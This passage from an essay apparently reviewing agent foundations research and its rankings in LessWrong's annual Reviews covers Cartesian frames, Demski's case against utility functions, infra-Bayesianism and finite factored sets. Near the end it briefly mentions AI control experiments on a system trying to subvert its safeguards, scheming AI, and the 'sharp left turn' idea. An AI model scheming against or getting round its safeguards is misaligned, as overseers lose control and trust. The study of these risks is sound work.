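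He also warned readers not to expect the theory to let them look at a neural network and find agents inside it. A frame takes the agent's freedom to choose as given, so we can't apply it directly to a system that follows deterministic laws. Someone first has to decide which part of the world is making choices and what those choices are. The frames don't solve the five-and-ten problem either, because their tables take the result of every option as given. A commenter on the first post raised a related difficulty. Different choices must sometimes lead to the same world or the frame is trivial, but the basic laws of physics don't merge different states into one. So the worlds in an interesting frame have to be simplified descriptions, chosen with the agent in mind, rather than complete physical states. Garrabrant intended the theory to work with such descriptions, but Cartesian frames do little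 to meet Shah's objection in the 2018 Review that theories of this kind are too far from real systems.

According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 211 people cast 2,877 votes on 121 posts. Users had nominated 400. "Introduction to Cartesian Frames" is in "Best of LessWrong", which means it finished in roughly the top 50.

Pace wrote the post's only review. The mathematics had made no sense to him the first few times he read it, but some examples then helped him understand it. He took from the post a way of thinking about his own life, in which having more agency means being able to make more facts about the world true or false. If he treats a constraint as something he could fight, he has more power than if he treats it as fixed. He had forgotten the central ideas when he cast his preliminary vote, but while writing the review he raised his vote to 9, the highest on the ballot, which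 used 45 of his 500 points. He said Garrabrant's formalism was valuable and impressive, but that he was endorsing the post mainly because it captured something philosophically important. That is a different test from Shah's, and a post can pass it without being useful to someone training an AI system. A few readers worked on the mathematics. One, who was formalising the results in higher-order logic so that a computer could check them, asked Garrabrant whether allowing only finite frames would lose much, and Garrabrant thought it would not.

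### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski had two posts on the foundations of rational choice in the same Review. "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", which is also in "Best of LessWrong", argues against an assumption he calls the reductive utility view. On this view, an agent's utility function scores each complete possible universe, described in terms of its most basic parts. The value of anything else, such as a friendship or a good dinner, is an average of the scores of the universes that contain it.

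One of Demski's objections is that preferences need not be about fundamental physics. People care about their friends without knowing what the universe is ultimately made of, and they wouldn't stop caring if physicists revised their theories. The other is that a utility function need not be computable. Take one that gives 1 if someone eventually presses a certain button and 0 if nobody ever does. This seems a reasonable thing to want, but no program can calculate the score by examining a universe piece by piece, because it can never confirm that the button will stay unpressed forever.

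His alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent gives probabilities and values directly to events it can think about, and the values must be consistent. If *X* and *Y* can't both happen, the value of "*X* or *Y*" must be the average of their separate values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if an agent gives rain a probability of 25% and a value of 2, and sun a probability of 75% and a value of 6, it must value "rain or sun" at 5. Such an agent chooses in much the same way as one that maximises expected utility, which is why the case is "orthodox", but it doesn't need a list of complete universes. Demski can therefore accept much of what Yudkowsky wrote about coherent decisions and still reject the picture of a utility function that often goes with it.

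*2020 Review Article*, an overview of the posts in that year's vote, calls the two positions the view from nowhere and the view from somewhere. Pace found the post shocking. In *Reviews 2020*, LessWrong's collection of reviews of that year's posts, he described feeling dread as he read the first half, because the view Demski was laying out as clearly wrong was one Pace held and relied on whenever he discussed Bayesian reasoning. In a more technical review, Kosoy described the proposal as replacing expected utility theory with a structure that has no explicit utility function, only quantities that correspond to conditional expectations of utility.

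"Radical Probabilism" challenges the standard account of beliefs, as the other post does for values. In the standard Bayesian account, an agent learns by becoming certain of something and then adjusting its other beliefs to fit. Jeffrey thought this was often unrealistic. His example was a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. The glimpse might raise someone's probability that the cloth is green from 30% to 70% without making them certain of any statement. Jeffrey's rule determines how their other probabilities should change as a result. If they think the cloth has an 80% chance of selling tomorrow if it is green and a 40% chance if it isn't, their overall probability of a sale should rise from 52% to 68%. Demski also defends Jeffrey's wider position, which permits still more ways of changing one's mind. This suits an embedded agent, whose probabilities may have to change as it thinks for longer,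 even if it has seen nothing new.

Pace saw the post, a long technical essay, as an extension of the philosophy of embedded agency, and remembered a strong sense of finally seeing a precise argument that used it. He gave it a 4 and said it might deserve a 9, but that he would have to reread it first. The difference between those two votes is 35 points.

### Infra-Bayesianism and Kosoy's defence of theory

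The introduction to infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and a researcher who posts as Diffractor, addresses the problem of embedded world-models, in which the agent is too small to store the true hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence is zero and leave the other digits open. Such a hypothesis corresponds to a set of probability distributions, one for each way of filling in what it leaves open. The agent picks the policy with the best worst case across the set.

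One reviewer called the infra-Bayesianism sequence their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 and added, "I say this without actually understanding it." They could explain the motivation, which was that Bayesian reasoning is too hard because it requires a probability for everything, and that simple rules that leave some things open might replace it. A year later, in *prizes for the 2021 review*, an organiser who also admitted to not really understanding infra-Bayesianism gave work on it an honourable mention. Endorsements like these are evidence that others recognise the problem and trust the researchers to make progress on it, but not that the theorems are right or that they help.

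A more informed, though hardly neutral, review in *Reviews 2020* came from someone working on the theory, who said that it had kept producing results and that they could by then explain much of it better than the original posts did. Their example was the "Nirvana trick", which lets the agent handle problems in which something predicts its behaviour by pretending that the agent gets an infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the prediction. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores those outcomes, so it considers only cases in which the prediction is correct. In the introduction this was an odd hack that happened to work, but the reviewer reported that it now followed naturally from the theory, which is the kind of progress a mathematician would hope to see.

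Kosoy also reviewed her own 2020 post on why mathematics is useful so often, and stood by it. She placed it in a continuing debate between researchers who prefer experiments and rules of thumb, known as prosaic alignment, and those who want to build a foundational theory first. She counted Ngo's "Realism about rationality" as part of the case against theory, and put her own research programme, which draws on the mathematics of machine learning, on the same side as MIRI's agent foundations. Her defence doesn't depend on MIRI's choice of problems, so someone could find Cartesian frames too far from any real machine and still agree with her that alignment needs a mathematical theory, perhaps one that starts from how machines learn.

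## From the 2021 Review to now: finite factored sets and later votes

After Cartesian frames, Garrabrant began studying what it means for one thing to come before another. In the 2021 interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan used the board game Go to illustrate the difficulty. A player forecasts a move's outcome and makes the move because of the forecast, which brings about the outcome. If the forecast is a simplified copy of the outcome, the outcome seems to determine the forecast, which determines the move, which determines the outcome. Garrabrant suspected that such loops come from confusing a thing with a simplified copy of it. He wanted a theory of time in which the simplified copy never comes later than the full version, and finite factored sets are the result.

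Garrabrant took the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation as his model. Pearl draws graphs with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. He showed that statistics alone can sometimes settle which way the arrows point. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), Garrabrant praised this work highly but called it "kind of cheating", because somebody has to choose the variables first. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables. Starting with every possible variable doesn't help, because many of them are exact functions of one another, and Pearl's basic method can't infer causes among such variables.

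### Partitions and factorizations

A partition divides a set into parts that don't overlap. It works like a question, with one part for each answer. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the question "even or odd?" gives the parts {0, 2} and {1, 3}. A factorization is a set of questions, each with more than one possible answer, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one element. "Even or odd?" and "small or large?" form a factorization if 0 and 1 count as small. "Even and large" picks out only 2, and each of the other three combinations also picks out one number.

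If we call 1 and 2 the inner numbers and 0 and 3 the outer ones, the four factorizations of this set are:

- "Which number is it?"
- "Small or large?" and "even or odd?"
- "Small or large?" and "inner or outer?"
- "Even or odd?" and "inner or outer?"

The three two-way questions can't all be used at once, because no number is small, even and inner. A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. A set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, a set of six has 61, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Garrabrant was surprised that these counts were missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a database of over 300,000 sequences, and added them in April 2021.

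### Histories and time

The questions in the factorization are called factors, and their answers determine the answer to any other question. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. In his summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah used strings of three bits, with one factor for each bit. If the variable is whether the string, read as a binary number, is at least 2, the history contains only the first two bits, because the third makes no difference.

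Garrabrant defines independence and time from histories:

- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- *X* is before *Y* if every factor in the history of *X* is also in the history of *Y*. It is strictly before *Y* if the history of *Y* also contains something more.

His main illustration is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the starting states of the cells. After one step, a cell's history is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25. One cell's state comes before another's if its block lies inside the other's, and the two are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap. Garrabrant compared histories to past light cones in physics, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

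A simplified description never has a larger history than the full description, because the full one determines the simplified one. That gives Garrabrant the ordering he wanted for the Go player. Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong, so a forecast isn't a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but thought a theory should still handle exact relationships well, because people reason with high-level models in which such relationships are common. For example, two calculators may differ physically, but for most purposes we can assume they will give the same answer.

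Orthogonality depends only on the structure of the set, so Garrabrant needed to connect it to statistics. To put probabilities on a factored set, we give each factor its own distribution and multiply, as if the factors were separate dice. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal if and only if they are independent under every such distribution, which he calls the fundamental theorem. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, but this needs a more complicated definition of orthogonality because evidence can make factors depend on each other. For example, if we learn that all three of Shah's bits are equal, we can no longer change the first without changing the others, so its history grows to include all three. Garrabrant's proof took about eight pages. Shah could follow each step but had no good intuition for why it works.

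### Which of two bits came first

Suppose someone records two bits, *X* and *Y*, many times. Let *Z* be *X* XOR *Y*, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

| *X* | *Y* | *Z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |

*X* and *Y* are correlated. *X* is 0 in 10% of cases and *Y* is 0 in 82%, so if they were independent, both would be 0 in 8.2% of cases, but both are 0 in 1%. A causal graph over *X* and *Y* alone can't explain the correlation any further. *X* may influence *Y*, *Y* may influence *X*, or something else may influence both.

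Garrabrant's next step is to ask about *Z*, which he treats as a variable like the other two. *Z* is 0 in 10% of cases, and *X* and *Z* are both 0 in 1%, which is exactly 10% of 10%. The other combinations also multiply correctly, so *X* and *Z* are independent. If we take this to mean that they are orthogonal, we can prove that *X* comes before *Y*:

1. *X* and *Z* are orthogonal, so their histories have no factor in common.
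2. Anyone who knows *Y* and *Z* can work out *X*. Every factor in the history of *X* is therefore in the history of *Y* or of *Z*.
3. None of them is in the history of *Z*, so they are all in the history of *Y*. That makes *X* before *Y*.
4. Suppose that *X* and *Y* had the same history. *Z* follows from *X* and *Y*, so its history would lie inside that of *X*. But the two have nothing in common, so the history of *Z* would be empty and *Z* could never vary. It does vary, so *X* is strictly before *Y*.

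The same argument puts *Z* before *Y*. The simplest explanation is that someone tossed two biased coins to get *X* and *Z*, each with a 10% chance of 0, and then set *Y* to 1 whenever *X* and *Z* differed.

The inference assumes that the independence of *X* and *Z* is not a coincidence, because the theorem is about every possible distribution and the data come from only one. The same table could arise if *Y* came first, with an 18% chance of being 1, and *X* then had a 50% chance of being 0 when *Y* was 1 and a 1 in 82 chance when *Y* was 0. But *X* and *Z* would then be independent only because the numbers are exactly right. If we change 1 in 82 to 1 in 80, they are no longer independent, while the two coins stay independent whatever their biases. One commenter pointed out that causal inference with graphs usually relies on the same kind of assumption.

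Fair coins are an example of such a coincidence. If each row has a 25% probability, any two of the three variables are independent, and the proof would put *X* before *Y* and also *Y* before *X*. Shah described this as an accident of the number one half. Another difficulty is that a finite sample of real data can show only that two variables are close to independent.

Garrabrant also saw the method as a way to tell which concepts are natural. He imagined an object that is blue or green and carries a 0 or a 1, with the colour and the number generated independently. Combining the two defines "grue" and "bleen", just as *Z* combines *X* and *Y*. Someone who knew the colour and the grueness could work out the number, so logic alone doesn't make colour more basic than grueness. But the independence of colour and number shows that colour comes before grueness.

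### Is it really time?

The commenter cousin_it doubted that "before" had much to do with causes. Suppose Alice knows the contents of three envelopes and Bob knows the contents of ten, including those three. By Garrabrant's definition, Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, whether she told him what she saw or he told her. The commenter thought the definition was closer to "depends on fewer basic facts". In another example, Alice tells Bob what is in three envelopes but keeps a fourth secret. Her knowledge isn't before his until she forgets the fourth envelope, and forgetting it seems to make her a cause of something that has already happened.

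Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he called the relation time rather than causation. He accepted that it can disagree with physical time. In his view a variable is just its information content, so Alice's knowledge with the fourth envelope and her knowledge without it are different variables, each with its own place in the order. This answers the objection consistently, but it makes "*X* comes before *Y*" in the two-bit example a weaker conclusion than it sounds. It identifies which facts the others depend on, and an engineer would need further assumptions to predict the effect of changing *X*.

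### The vote and the follow-up

According to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (Raemon, 2023), 238 people voted, and "Finite Factored Sets" came 24th of 149 posts. "Selection Theorems", by the independent researcher John Wentworth, came 25th. It proposes working out what kinds of agents evolution, training and markets tend to produce. Kosoy's "Infra-Bayesian physicalism" came 51st, and "Saving Time", in which Garrabrant explained the motivation for finite factored sets, came 59th.

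The highest-ranked post about MIRI's wider outlook was "Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty", in tenth place. The organiser who awarded the prizes found it hard to read and lacking clear takeaways, but moved it up a prize tier because it had started important conversations. Other debates of this kind did no better than the mathematical posts. "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions" was 58th, one place above "Saving Time".

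The only review of "Finite Factored Sets" came from someone who had thought about the theory a good deal over a year or two but still kept going back to Pearl's diagrams, without being sure why. The reviewer partly blamed the presentation. Garrabrant trained in combinatorics, one of the reviewer's least favourite branches of mathematics, and the reviewer found it easier to follow a comment that described the theory as a generalisation of Pearl's. The complaint is more about how the theory is explained than whether it is correct, but it matters because the theory is meant to replace a tool people already use, and few others will use it if a sympathetic reader doesn't after a year.

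Much of the follow-up work has tried to solve that problem. Magdalena Wache's illustrated introduction has the most karma of any post on LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, with 183 points to 151 for Garrabrant's original talk. Filan and Thomas Kehrenberg wrote up worked examples, Matthias Mayer published a reformulation, and Garrabrant wrote another post, "Counterfactability". Neither Wache's post nor Mayer's appears in the ranked results of the 2022 or 2023 Review. Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and three colleagues later developed the theory in an academic paper on "factored space models", which they present as an alternative to causal graphs for cases where some variables are exact functions of others.

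The work on agents has gone more slowly. Garrabrant had hoped to use factored sets as a successor to Cartesian frames, with the agent and its environment as two factors of the world. He also hoped to untangle the loops that arise when agents reason about themselves. Shah noted in his summary that nobody had yet done this, beyond a few examples of causal inference. The original theory also covers only finite sets, and Garrabrant expected the fundamental theorem to fail for infinitely many factors.

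### The 2022 and 2023 Reviews

In several of the highest-ranked posts in the next two Reviews, MIRI staff discussed the danger from AI and what to do about it. Theoretical work on agents did moderately well.

| Review | Theory of agents | MIRI staff on AI risk and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority", 17th; "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation", 42nd | "AGI Ruin", 1st; "Death With Dignity", 2nd; "Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects", 6th |
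| 2023 | "Natural Latents: The Math", 17th; "The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023", 47th; "FixDT", 57th | "Focus on the places where you feel shocked everyone's dropping the ball", 2nd; "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", 6th |

A strategic post can rank high even if voters don't accept its conclusions. "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin", took third place in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Voters who ranked both posts highly may simply have found the argument between them useful.

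"Why Agent Foundations?" is Wentworth's case for the field. He starts from the problem that a measure of what we want tends to stop working once a powerful optimiser pushes on it, because the optimiser finds ways to raise the measure without producing the thing itself. Wentworth thinks some definitions don't fail in this way. If two variables have zero correlation, one may still reveal a lot about the other, but if they share no information in the mathematical sense, nobody can exploit a hidden connection, however clever they are. He hopes that researchers can find similarly robust definitions for ideas such as agency and human values. The example supports the claim that robust definitions exist, but information is a far simpler idea than human values, so Ngo's old question about momentum and fitness applies here too. (Ngo himself has since moved much closer to Wentworth's side.)

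The best-placed theoretical work in the 2023 Review came from outside MIRI. Wentworth's "Natural Latents: The Math" is about the conditions under which different minds should end up with the same concepts. A critical survey of his wider programme, "Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques", placed three spots higher. Kosoy's research agenda ranked 47th. Demski's "FixDT" and "Teleosemantics!" ranked outside the top 50, at 57th and 86th, and Garrabrant had no post on the list.

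First place went to "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion", which reports experiments on how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to get round its safeguards. This approach needs a way to limit the damage an agent can do, but not a theory of what agents are. Wentworth answered with "The Case Against AI Control Research". Raemon didn't fully agree with it, but wrote in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* that it had changed his worldview more directly than any other review that year. He found it useful to ask how dangerous a scheming AI would be at each stage of development, and what else would have to go right at that stage. He also praised a long review by Steven Byrnes of the debate over the "sharp left turn", an idea from MIRI's Nate Soares that an AI's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour does not.

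### MIRI changes course

MIRI had by then lost confidence that technical research would be enough. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent foundations team left later that year. In the 2018 Review, Demski had also been pessimistic about learning enough in time, but chose to work as if it were possible. MIRI now preferred to campaign for more time. That decision is compatible with thinking that a mathematical theory of agents is possible and necessary.

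Gretta Duleba described the new approach in "MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy", which received 218 comments, but LessWrong's list of 2024 posts shows no review of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith won the 2024 Review and had six posts in the top 50. Agent foundations researchers remained prominent as reviewers. In *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, RobertM credited Kosoy with "holding down the fort" and valued her reviews because she has a coherent worldview of her own and picks posts that other reviewers tend to skip.

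The 2025 Review has no results yet. Every Review since the second has opened in the first five days of December, and recent results have come out in early February, so its ranking should appear in February 2027.
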